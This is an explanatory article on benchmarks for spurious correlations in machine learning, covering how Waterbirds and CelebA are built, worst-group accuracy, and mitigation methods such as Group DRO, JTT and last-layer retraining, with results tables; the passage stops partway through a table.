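# Benchmarks for Spurious Correlations: What Waterbirds, CelebA and Their Successors Measure

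## What is a spurious correlation, and how can a benchmark test for it?

An image classifier is a program that learns to sort pictures into fixed categories from examples that people have already sorted. Sometimes it learns to go by an object's surroundings instead of the object. To create such a case, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, pasted photographs of waterbirds mostly onto pictures of water and photographs of landbirds mostly onto pictures of land, then trained a neural network to tell the two kinds of bird apart. The network got 97.3% of test pictures right on average, but 60.0% on the combination of bird and background that it handled worst, where random guessing would get 50%. When they stopped training after a single pass through the data, the average was still 93.8%, but accuracy on the worst combination was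 6.7%, about what a classifier would score if it mostly ignored the bird and went by the background.

The link between water and waterbirds in those training pictures is a spurious correlation. This means that a feature is statistically linked to the label (the correct answer for each example) in the training data, but may not be where people use the model. A decision rule that relies on such a feature is a shortcut, though researchers also use the word loosely for the feature itself. The bird is the core feature, the one that defines the label.

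Statisticians use the term more strictly. They call a correlation spurious when it isn't causal, either because it arose by chance or because a third variable drives both. Many useful correlations are spurious by that standard. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon drives both, so changing the tide wouldn't change the moonlight, but a model might still predict tides reasonably well from the brightness of the night. Bell and Wang reviewed machine-learning papers on the subject and found that very few used a causal definition. Researchers instead objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, it failed on new data, a person wouldn't use it, or it did social harm.

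A correlation can be open to one of these objections and not another. The definition above calls a correlation spurious if it fails on new data, so nobody can tell from the training set alone whether a correlation is spurious. Water in a photograph is decent evidence of a waterbird, and it may always remain so for someone sorting holiday photographs from a single lake.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give a toy example of why ordinary testing misses the problem. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could classify these pictures in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. Researchers usually test a model on examples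 held back at random from the same collection. Any of the three would work on such a test, because the held-back stars and moons are in the same corners as in training. The network had learned position, but this became clear only when Geirhos and colleagues tested it on pictures where position no longer went with shape, and its accuracy fell to chance.

Geirhos and colleagues describe a shortcut as a rule that passes a test drawn from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data that differ from it systematically. Nothing in the training pictures shows that shape is the right feature to use. That expectation comes from people, and whoever designs a test for shortcuts has to build it into the test.

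Research on spurious correlations goes by several names. Delzer and Bender (2026) list some of them in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, including "simplicity bias" and "the Clever Hans effect", named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by picking up on signals unrelated to the sums. They complain that researchers in each tradition mostly cite work from within it.

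### Why minimizing average loss lets shortcuts through

The baseline in nearly all of this work is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is just ordinary training. It picks the parameters θ that make the average loss over the n training examples as small as possible:

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{ERM}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)$$

Here x_i is an input, y_i is its label, and the loss ℓ is a penalty that grows as the model's output gets further from the label. Every example has equal weight, whether rare or common. Suppose that 96% of the training pictures show a bird on its expected background. A rule that looks only at the background gets only the other 4% wrong. A rule that looks only at the bird, and fails on birds that are hard to make out, might get 10% wrong, so the background rule would have the lower average error. *Spurious Correlations in Machine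 Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) states more generally that ERM will favour the spurious feature when it tracks the label closely and is easier to learn than the core feature.

That arithmetic is only a partial explanation, since a large network can drive its training loss to almost nothing on every example. The bird network that scored 60.0% on its worst combination had classified all of its training pictures correctly, including the exceptions. When the loss is that low, the average no longer distinguishes a network that recognises birds from one that relies on the background and has memorised the few exceptions. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) argues that large models tend to learn the second solution because it requires memorising fewer examples. In the paper's simulations, bigger models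 made more errors on new examples that broke the correlation, even though the training loss gave such examples extra weight. Replacing the spurious feature with noise removed the harm from size.

### Scoring each group by itself

A benchmark is a shared dataset with a fixed way of scoring, on which researchers compare methods. To test whether a model relies on a shortcut, the dataset has to record the shortcut as well as the label. The variable that represents the shortcut is called the spurious attribute. In Waterbirds, it is whether the background is water or land. A group is all the examples that share one label and one value of that attribute, so two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. Group labels identify each example's group. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are the minority groups. They break the correlation between bird and background, which exists in the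 training data only because these groups are rare there.

The usual score is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over all the groups:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy}(\theta)=\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ \mathrm{acc}_g(\theta)$$

where acc_g is the share of test examples in group g that the model labels correctly. An invented example shows how far this can sit from the average. Take a classifier that mostly follows the background, and give it 1,000 test pictures in the same proportions as the training set:

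| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 475 of 480 right (99%) | 1 of 20 right (5%) |
| Landbird | 2 of 20 right (10%) | 475 of 480 right (99%) |

It gets 953 pictures right, for an average accuracy of 95.3%, but its worst-group accuracy is 5%. A second classifier, which relies on the bird and gets 90% right in every group, has an average and a worst-group accuracy of 90%. Ranking the two by average accuracy would put the one that relies on the background first.

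Worst-group accuracy also sets a lower bound on the model's accuracy when the same four groups appear in a different mix. Accuracy on any mix is a weighted average of the four group accuracies, so it can't fall below the lowest of them. Sagawa and colleagues start from this idea. They want a model that does well on any mixture of the groups, and the worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the lowest accuracy. But the bound covers only the listed groups. A waterbird on snow belongs to none of the four, and a change within a group, such as worse light or a different camera, can also push accuracy below the reported figure.

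For most benchmarks of this type, researchers choose an attribute, find or build a training set in which it usually goes with the label, and then test in a way that keeps large groups from hiding the results on small ones. Researchers composed the pictures in Waterbirds, the bird dataset from the opening example, so for the test they could put half of each kind of bird on each background. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, with blond hair as the label and gender as the attribute. It has few blond men and nobody can generate more, so researchers score each group separately and accept that some groups are small.

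Balancing the test set changes what a plain average means. If all four groups were the same size, the average accuracy of the background follower in the table would drop from 95.3% to about 53%. Sagawa and colleagues therefore weight each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training set when they report an average for Waterbirds. This is why one network can have an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% on the same test.

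The same method can be used on data other than images. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. When the second sentence contradicts the first, it often contains a negation word such as "never" or "nobody", so the attribute is whether it has such a word. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) applies the same definition of groups to AI agents that choose between software tools. An agent may search the web when given a maths problem if the problem contains a cue that accompanied web-search questions in training.

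Reliance on spurious correlations is easy to confuse with two related problems, adversarial examples and distribution shift. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, usually invisibly, to make a particular model fail. A shortcut benchmark needs no such alteration, though Geirhos and colleagues think adversarial examples may also result partly from shortcuts. Distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the data a model is later used on. Waterbirds and similar benchmarks test a narrow form of it, in which the groups stay the same and only their proportions change.

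### Training methods that try to prevent it

Mitigation methods are changes to training meant to make a model rely less on the shortcut. The simplest rebalance the data. Reweighting divides each example's loss by its group's share of the training set, so that every group counts equally. Resampling gets a similar effect by drawing from each group equally often, or by discarding examples until every group is the size of the smallest. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, recommend trying the discarding method first, because it trains faster and holds up better over long training runs than reweighting.

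Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, replaces the average in ERM with a maximum over groups:

$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{DRO}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta)$$

Here L_g(θ) is the average loss over the training examples in group g. For a given θ, the maximum is the highest average loss of any group, and the minimization is over θ, to make that loss as low as possible. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it while the group's loss is high. Reweighting instead sets the weights in advance from group sizes, which works poorly when a small group is easy or a large one is hard. On MultiNLI, fixed weights gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, slightly below the 66.4% of ERM, and Group DRO reached 77.7%.

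Group DRO can still fail for the same reason as ERM. If a network fits every training example, every group's loss is close to zero, so minimizing the largest group loss has little further effect. Sagawa and colleagues found this on CelebA, where both methods had 41.1% accuracy on the worst group after training to that point. When they stopped training early, Group DRO reached 88.3% and ERM 25.0%.

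Group DRO and group reweighting both need a group label for every training example, and such labels cost money. In *Just Train Twice* (JTT), Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) instead infer the hard cases from a first model's mistakes. JTT trains a model briefly by ERM, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and then trains a final model on a dataset in which those examples are repeated many times. This should work if the briefly trained model has learned little besides the shortcut, because its mistakes will then fall mostly in the minority groups. Liu and colleagues still used group labels on a small validation set, the held-out data on which researchers choose a method's settings.

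An image network turns a picture into a list of numerical features, and its last layer weighs those features to produce a label. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), from *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), trains the whole network by ERM and then retrains only the last layer, on a small set in which the groups are equally large. This can work only if the features already describe the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on their own rebuild of the Waterbirds data by replacing the backgrounds of the test pictures with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% for an ERM network, and from 38.4% to 94% for a network that had seen no exceptions in training.

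Those networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, so they may have learned some features of birds before the experiment. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained smaller networks from scratch on images with a simple digit in the top half and a harder core feature in the bottom half. They could usually recover the core feature from inside these networks too. Recovery broke down when the digit matched the label in every training example and the core feature was as hard as telling cars from trucks.

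## How are Waterbirds and CelebA built, and what do their scores measure?

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of photographs of 200 bird species that includes an outline of every bird. The backgrounds come from Places, a collection of photographs sorted by type of location. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are all forests, either bamboo or broadleaf.

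Sagawa and colleagues labeled each bird by species, as a waterbird if it was a seabird (such as an albatross, gull, pelican or tern) or waterfowl (such as a grebe, mallard or merganser), and as a landbird otherwise. They kept CUB's split between training and test pictures and moved a random fifth of the training pictures into a validation set. In the training set, they put 95% of each kind of bird on the matching background and 5% on the other. In the validation and test sets, they put half of each kind on each background.

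Sagawa and colleagues used the CelebA photographs unedited and kept the official split. Each face already came with a list of yes-or-no attributes, including "blond hair" and "male", and any correlation between these two attributes comes from the photographs themselves.

*Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the size of every group:

| Group | Training | Share of training set | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
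| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 133 | 642 |
| Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44.0% | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Non-blond man | 66,874 | 41.1% | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% | 182 | 180 |

That makes 4,795 training pictures for Waterbirds and 162,770 for CelebA. Researchers still use these splits: the Waterbirds counts in *SAGE* (2026) are identical.

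### Why the two benchmarks pose different problems

A classifier that ignores the bird and predicts "waterbird" whenever the background is water would get 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training pictures right, or 95.0%. Its 240 errors would be the 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land, which are all the pictures in the minority groups. It would score 50% on the test set, where each kind of bird is split evenly between land and water backgrounds.

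The equivalent rule on CelebA ignores hair and labels every woman "blond" and every man "not blond". It is right for the 22,880 blond women and the 66,874 non-blond men, or 89,754 of 162,770 images (55.1%). A classifier that always answered "not blond" would get 138,503 right (85.1%). Ordinary training does not favor the gender rule, because it is 30 points less accurate than giving that same answer for every image.

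The odds in the training sets show where the difference comes from. The rarer label is "waterbird" in Waterbirds and "blond" in CelebA.

| Odds of the rarer label | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Without knowing the attribute | 1 to 3.3 | 1 to 5.7 |
| Attribute favours it (water, woman) | 5.7 to 1 | 1 to 3.1 |
| Attribute counts against it (land, man) | 1 to 62 | 1 to 48 |

In Waterbirds, the more likely label depends on the background, whereas in CelebA "not blond" is more likely for both women and men. Gender can therefore only change how much evidence from the hair a classifier needs before it answers "blond". A network that weighed hair and gender according to the odds in the training data would need much stronger evidence for a man, so it might classify a man with very fair hair correctly and a man with darker blond hair incorrectly. The correlation coefficient between label and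 attribute is 0.87 in the Waterbirds training set and 0.31 in CelebA.

The idea of a minority group also fits Waterbirds better than CelebA. Women who aren't blond are exceptions to the supposed link between women and blond hair, but they are the largest group in CelebA. Blond men are the only exceptions that are also rare.

This makes a low worst-group score on CelebA harder to interpret. The classifier that always answers "not blond" has 0% accuracy on blond men, even though it doesn't use gender. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) points out that both training sets combine a spurious correlation with class imbalance, meaning that one label is much rarer than the other. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses a simplified linear model in which the rarity of the label and each shortcut add separate shifts to the decision, measured in log-odds. If we apply the same addition to the counts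 above, the rarity of blond hair makes up about 45% of the log-odds against the correct label for a blond man, and his gender makes up the rest. For a waterbird on land, the rarity of waterbirds makes up about 29%.

Comparing groups that share a label helps to separate the two effects. Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, report all four group accuracies for an ordinary network on Waterbirds. The network correctly classified 95.3% of landbirds on land and 40.8% on water, compared with 77.0% of waterbirds on water and 12.5% on land. Accuracy was therefore 54.5 points lower on the unusual background for landbirds and 64.5 points lower for waterbirds. On their usual backgrounds, waterbirds still scored 18.3 points below landbirds. The smaller number of waterbirds in training may explain that gap, since bird and background don't conflict in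 either of those groups.

A network may use cues other than these two attributes. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, examined what small networks learn fastest. They used the neural tangent kernel, which describes mathematically how a network's outputs change during training, to split the output into components. Each component has a number, its eigenvalue, that determines how fast the network learns it. They then mapped which pixels each component depended on. On Waterbirds, the components learned fastest depended on the background, as expected. On CelebA, they depended more on the edges of the face or the background of the photograph than on the hair. The edges of a face may be a cue to gender, but the benchmark doesn't group pictures by what is behind the person, so its score can't isolate errors caused by the photograph's background.

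### The original results, and why Group DRO needed regularization

Regularization is any measure that limits how closely a network can fit its training data. Sagawa and colleagues tried two kinds. One was early stopping, which here meant a single pass through the data. The other was a penalty on large weights, which adds a term to the loss:

$$\text{loss}+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

The usual value of λ for their network, a ResNet-50, is 0.0001. They raised it to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. With ordinary settings and full training, ERM had an average accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA. The worst-group accuracies were much lower, and regularization moved ERM and Group DRO in opposite directions:

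| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings, full training | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With ordinary settings, both methods fitted practically every training picture, so Group DRO had no large group loss to reduce. A network can memorise the 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land without learning anything that helps it classify the 642 in the test set.

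A strong penalty prevents the network from fitting the training set perfectly, and the training objective determines which pictures it gets wrong. With ERM, the network misclassified many pictures from the rare group, because those errors barely affect the average, and worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds training set fell to 35.7%. Group DRO kept that accuracy at 97.5%. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so each method's test score followed its training score.

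Waterbirds is a partial exception to this account. Group DRO did 17 points better than ERM there, even with ordinary settings and when both had fitted the training set perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues say the two methods perform similarly in that setting, but this is true only of CelebA and MultiNLI.

Regularization also left some of the gap in place. Under the strong penalty, Group DRO's accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, against 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an allowance for group size to each group's loss before taking the maximum:

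$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{adj}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\left\{L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}$$

Here n_g is the number of training examples in group g, and C is a constant the researcher chooses. The allowance for the 56 waterbirds on land is about eight times that for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training gives the small group more weight. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by about one point.

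After a wider search over settings, Group DRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. Group reweighting reached 88.0% and 83.3%, and ERM reached 63.7% and 47.8%.

A network trained on much less data can score nearly as well. In their later paper on overparameterization, Sagawa and colleagues discarded CelebA pictures until all four groups had 1,387, which left 3.4% of the training set. A large network trained on this remainder had 84.9% accuracy on its worst group. When they kept all the data and reweighted the groups, the smallest network they tried had 74.4% accuracy on its worst group, and the largest ones fell below 40%. At least under reweighting, then, including the other 157,000 pictures lowered a large network's worst-group accuracy.

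### Later scores and the room left for improvement

The tuned Group DRO scores from 2019 are still high compared with later results. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared 22 methods using SubpopBench, a software library that runs them under a common procedure. LISA, which trains on blends of pairs of examples, scored best on Waterbirds, and deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the last layer, scored best on CelebA.

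| Source | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Group DRO, tuned | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Bell and colleagues | Group DRO | 84.8% | 87.2% |
| Bell and colleagues | Best of 22 methods | 87.0% | 87.8% |

Group DRO's Waterbirds score differs by almost 7 points between the two papers, while in Bell and colleagues' comparison it is only 2 points behind the best method. How researchers implement and tune a method can therefore affect its score more than the choice between good methods. Most methods score well below the best, and the average worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 78.4% in the published SubpopBench results that Bell and colleagues analysed.

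The baselines vary even more, so a gain over ERM means little unless the reader also knows how well ERM did. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), an ERM network got 72.9% of waterbirds on land right, and DFR raised this to 92.6%. Gowda and colleagues tested whether a frozen language model could help to train an image network. Their ordinary network got 12.5% of the same group right, and their better variant reached 20.2%, which is still far below both chance and the ERM score from 2019.

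Average accuracies need the same caution, because they depend on how the groups are weighted. Gowda and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 62.6% for their baseline, which is close to its plain average over the test pictures. Weighting the four groups by their share of the training set, as Sagawa and colleagues do, gives the same network an average of about 88%.

Gowda and colleagues also use a "Skewed-CelebA", in which hair colour is the shortcut. Its training set consists mostly of blond women and non-blond men, so hair colour and gender predict each other. Non-blond women have the lowest baseline score, at 27.7%. In ordinary CelebA they are the largest training group, so scores on the two datasets aren't comparable, despite their similar names.

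The best scores in the table fall about 7 points short of 100% on Waterbirds and 11 points short on CelebA. These results come from ResNet-50, a network design from 2016. They don't show how a newer network, pretrained on far more images, would do with ordinary training, so part of the remaining gap may be due to the networks rather than the mitigation methods.

The two usual text benchmarks appear to have more room for improvement. For MultiNLI, the sentence-pair task in which negation words are the shortcut, Sagawa and colleagues made six groups from three labels and the presence or absence of "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The smallest group has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples, and in these the second sentence contains a negation word but follows from the first. CivilComments is a collection of online comments labeled as toxic or not, and the attribute is whether a comment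 mentions a demographic group, such as a religion. In Bell and colleagues' comparison, Group DRO was the best method on both, with worst-group accuracies of 75.6% on MultiNLI and 72.5% on CivilComments. However, Bell and colleagues doubt that MultiNLI is a valid test of shortcut mitigation and note that its makers didn't design it as one.

### Land birds with a waterbird label

Wrong labels may explain some of the errors models make on Waterbirds. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) lists CUB species with a water or land label for each. The Western Meadowlark, the Western Wood Pewee and the Eastern Towhee are all labeled "water", although they live in grassland, woods and scrub. The Green-tailed Towhee is labeled "land".

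None of the three belongs to the seabirds or waterfowl that Sagawa and colleagues name. The error may have come from their names, since "Western" and "Eastern" both contain the letters "tern", and terns are on the list of seabirds. A program that searched for "tern" anywhere in a species name would have picked up all three but not the Green-tailed Towhee.

CUB's 200 species have about 29 test pictures each, so three species have about 87. Half of those are on land backgrounds, which makes about 43 of the 642 test pictures of "waterbirds on land", or 7%. A classifier that recognised every bird correctly would therefore get only about 93% on this group. The best scores on it, 91.4% and 92.6%, are already close to that.

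A network could still score above 93%, because the training set has the same mistakes and the network could learn to count meadowlarks as waterbirds. The mistakes may also encourage networks to rely on the background. About 72 training pictures show one of the mislabeled species, and nearly all of them should have a water background, since the background matches the label 95% of the time. A meadowlark doesn't look much like a gull or a duck, so the water is the easiest clue to its label.

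### Pasted birds

Every Waterbirds image shows a bird pasted onto a background, so the presence of a cut edge doesn't reveal the bird's label. The pasting could still affect scores. A sharp outline might make the bird easier to tell apart from the scene than in a real photograph. A loose outline might include a rim of the original water or foliage, giving a further cue to the label. Either effect would limit what we can infer from a Waterbirds score about ordinary photographs.

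Researchers can change the background of a Waterbirds image without altering the bird. Bell and colleagues did this to make Citybirds, which uses urban and rural scenes as backgrounds, and Alavi made a version of Waterbirds with two shortcuts.

The same property can make a method look better than it is. Alavi's procedure trains a network on edited pictures, for example with a new background, so that the network learns to ignore whatever the edits change. He reports that, on Waterbirds, the procedure beats methods that use group labels when it can choose from a library of the exact editing operations that fit the benchmarks. When software had to generate the edits, the procedure beat ERM on five of six benchmarks but did worse than with exact edits. Someone with a new collection of real photographs would have to rely on generated edits.

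### How precise is a worst-group score?

CelebA's test set has 19,962 pictures, but its worst-group score usually depends on just 180 of them, the blond men. The tuned Group DRO score of 88.9% corresponds to 160 correct answers out of 180. If those 180 are a random sample of such pictures, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$0.889\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.889\times0.111}{180}}=0.889\pm0.046$$

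or 84.3% to 93.5%. Reweighting scored 83.3%, or 150 out of 180, with an interval of 77.9% to 88.8%. Ten photographs separate the two methods, and their intervals overlap. Both methods labelled the same pictures, so a picture-by-picture comparison might settle the matter where the two totals can't. The 41-point difference between Group DRO and ERM is far too large to be sampling error.

Each of the smallest groups in the Waterbirds test set has 642 pictures, so a score of 91.4% on one of them has a margin of error of about 2.2 points either way, which is larger than the gap between many competing methods.

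These intervals only cover uncertainty from the choice of test pictures. Retraining a network from a different random start can also change its score, especially when a group has only 56 training examples. Sagawa and colleagues found that worst-group error was unstable from one pass through the data to the next, so they averaged it over the last ten passes. Taking the lowest of four group scores also biases the result slightly downward when the groups are about equally hard, because the lowest score tends to come from a group that scored badly by chance.

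Label errors also matter more in a small group. CelebA labels hair only as blond or not blond, but the line between blond and light brown is often a matter of judgement. Each disputed label among the 180 blond men moves the score by more than half a point. If nine of them weren't really blond, a classifier that judged hair perfectly would score 95%. Sagawa and colleagues mention that one group in a real dataset may have more wrong labels than another, and the benchmark doesn't separate errors caused by wrong labels from errors caused by reliance on a shortcut.

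### The gender attribute in CelebA

Bell and colleagues stress that CelebA's "male" attribute records what an annotator concluded from a photograph. They object that CelebA treats gender as binary and that this reinforces views that can harm people who are non-binary or don't conform to gender norms. They argue that researchers should stop using CelebA as a benchmark.

This objection is separate from whether CelebA works as a test. Bell and colleagues think researchers should give it up even though it meets their own criteria, because ERM fails on some groups, methods get clearly different scores, and the results tend to agree with those of similar benchmarks. Giving it up would do the field fairly little harm, since researchers can test the same methods on Waterbirds or Citybirds without classifying anyone's gender, though the field would lose a correlation that occurs naturally in photographs.

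The exact attribute may also matter less than the benchmark's definition implies. In a supplementary experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the "male" attribute in Group DRO's training with "wearing lipstick" and added four attributes as distractions: eyeglasses, smiling, double chin and oval face. The five attributes and the hair label make 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the real attribute and 37.8% for ERM. An imperfect stand-in for gender gave most of the benefit, even among several irrelevant attributes, but Sagawa and colleagues had to know enough about the shortcut to include lipstick.

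## How much do methods need to be told about the shortcut?

Group DRO requires a background label for every training picture in Waterbirds, but a researcher's knowledge of the shortcut can also raise a score in less obvious ways. DFR uses group labels to assemble a balanced set for retraining the last layer. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes Spread Spurious Attribute, a method that trains a model on a few group labels to predict the groups of other examples, then runs Group DRO with those predictions. JTT uses no group labels in either of its training rounds, but Liu and colleagues chose its settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When researchers call a method "label-free", they often mean only that it needs no group labels in training.

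### What JTT's first model gets wrong

JTT's first round lasts for T passes through the data, and the training examples that the network then gets wrong form the error set E. The second round minimizes

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{up}}\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(\theta;x,y)+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

where λ_up is the extra weight on the examples in E. The researcher has to choose both T and λ_up.

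If the first network relied only on the background, it would misclassify exactly the 240 minority-group pictures in Waterbirds, and JTT would recover those groups without group labels. If it had learned to recognise birds instead, most of its mistakes would be on pictures with odd poses, poor light or wrong labels, and the second round would give those extra weight. If it had trained long enough to fit every picture, E would be empty and JTT would be the same as ERM. JTT's results therefore depend heavily on T, the number of passes for which the first network trains. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when T was between 40 and 60 and fell outside that range.

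Liu and colleagues report how over-represented each group was in the error set. Combining their figures with the group sizes gives approximate counts for Waterbirds:

| Group | Training pictures | Pictures in the error set | Share of the error set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 19% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 69 | 27% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 53% |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 1% |

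The error set includes most of the waterbirds on land but little more than a third of the landbirds on water. Over half of it is waterbirds on water, for which the shortcut gives the right answer. By the same calculation, about three quarters of the CelebA error set are blond women. Liu and colleagues suspect this happens because "waterbird" and "blond" are the rarer labels, so the first network underpredicts them.

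When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from JTT's error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they swapped every picture in the set for a random one from the same group, it fell only to 86.0%. The mix of groups therefore matters much more than the particular pictures. JTT seems to work as a rough form of group reweighting, and some of its benefit comes from giving the rarer label more weight.

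Balancing the labels doesn't require knowing the shortcut. *Contrastive Adapters* mentions two ways to do it before ordinary training, by discarding examples from the larger classes or by sampling every class equally often. These are the class-level counterparts of the group balancing that Idrissi and colleagues recommend. Liu and colleagues note that simple label balancing did about as well as Group DRO on the worst group in CivilComments. A high score on that benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method has dealt with the shortcut.

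### Choosing settings without group labels

Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when researchers choose the settings by average validation accuracy. They did this for JTT and two other methods that use no group labels in training. CVaR DRO minimizes the average loss over whichever fraction of the examples currently has the highest loss. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains two networks side by side, the first deliberately biased towards easy examples, and gives more weight in the second to examples the first finds hard. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the test set:

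| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

Plain ERM scored 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA when tuned for the worst group, better than any of the three methods tuned for the average. The validation group labels mattered more than the method. On Waterbirds, JTT beat ERM by 14 points when both were tuned with the labels, but JTT's own score fell 24 points without them. The comparison leaves out ERM tuned for the average, so we can't tell whether JTT still helps when nobody has group labels.

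The likely reason is that the network memorises the exceptions, which also made Group DRO fail without regularization. Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy usually led to a weaker penalty on large weights and longer training, both of which allow this memorisation.

A small number of group labels can be enough. JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds when the validation set was cut from 1,199 pictures to 119, though it fell to 76.0% when that smaller set was halved. On CelebA, a twentieth of the validation set was enough for 82.2%, and a random twentieth would include only about nine blond men. Labelling a hundred pictures takes an afternoon at most. Defining the groups is harder because, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, somebody has to know about the correlation first. In a dataset with two shortcuts, such as UrbanCars, a validation score based on one of them may not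 reveal a model's reliance on the other.

### Eight exceptions to learn from

Delzer and Bender tested mitigation methods with much less data, to imitate fields such as medicine where images are scarce and the validation set has the same bias as the training set. They used five image collections:

- Squares is an artificial task in which the label is the brightness of a small square and the shortcut is the brightness of the background.
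- CelebA Smiling has a watermark on every face, and its opacity is the shortcut.
- CelebA Blond has gender as the shortcut.
- Camelyon17 contains microscope images of healthy and cancerous tissue from two hospitals, whose images differ in colour.
- Follicles contains images of ovarian follicles, and the task is to judge how mature each one is. Size is the shortcut, because mature follicles are usually larger but size isn't a valid criterion.

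Each collection except Follicles supplies two versions of a dataset, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matches the label in 98% of the images of both classes. In the asymmetric version, the shortcut is evenly split in one class and takes a single value in 98% of the other. In both versions, a minority group has eight training images and two validation images. Follicles keeps its natural proportions, with at least 93 training images in every group.

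Delzer and Bender trained a small network, ResNet-18, by ERM without pretraining, then tried to repair it with five methods: DFR, Group DRO, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). P-ClArC and RR-ClArC use labelled examples to find a direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the shortcut. P-ClArC removes differences between images along that direction, and RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty on how much its output changes along it. CFKD uses a generative model to alter each image until the network's prediction changes. A teacher then judges whether the true class has changed too. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with its original label.

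With true group labels for the four methods that need them, worst-group accuracy on the test sets was as follows:

| Dataset | Unrepaired | Group DRO | DFR | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 50.3% | 4.8% | 53.6% | 37.3% | 88.3% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 58.8% | 50.0% | 81.0% | 63.0% | 78.0% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 4.8% | 34.1% | 32.6% | 27.6% | 51.2% |
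| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | 42.7% | 1.5% | 65.4% | 14.3% | 84.4% |
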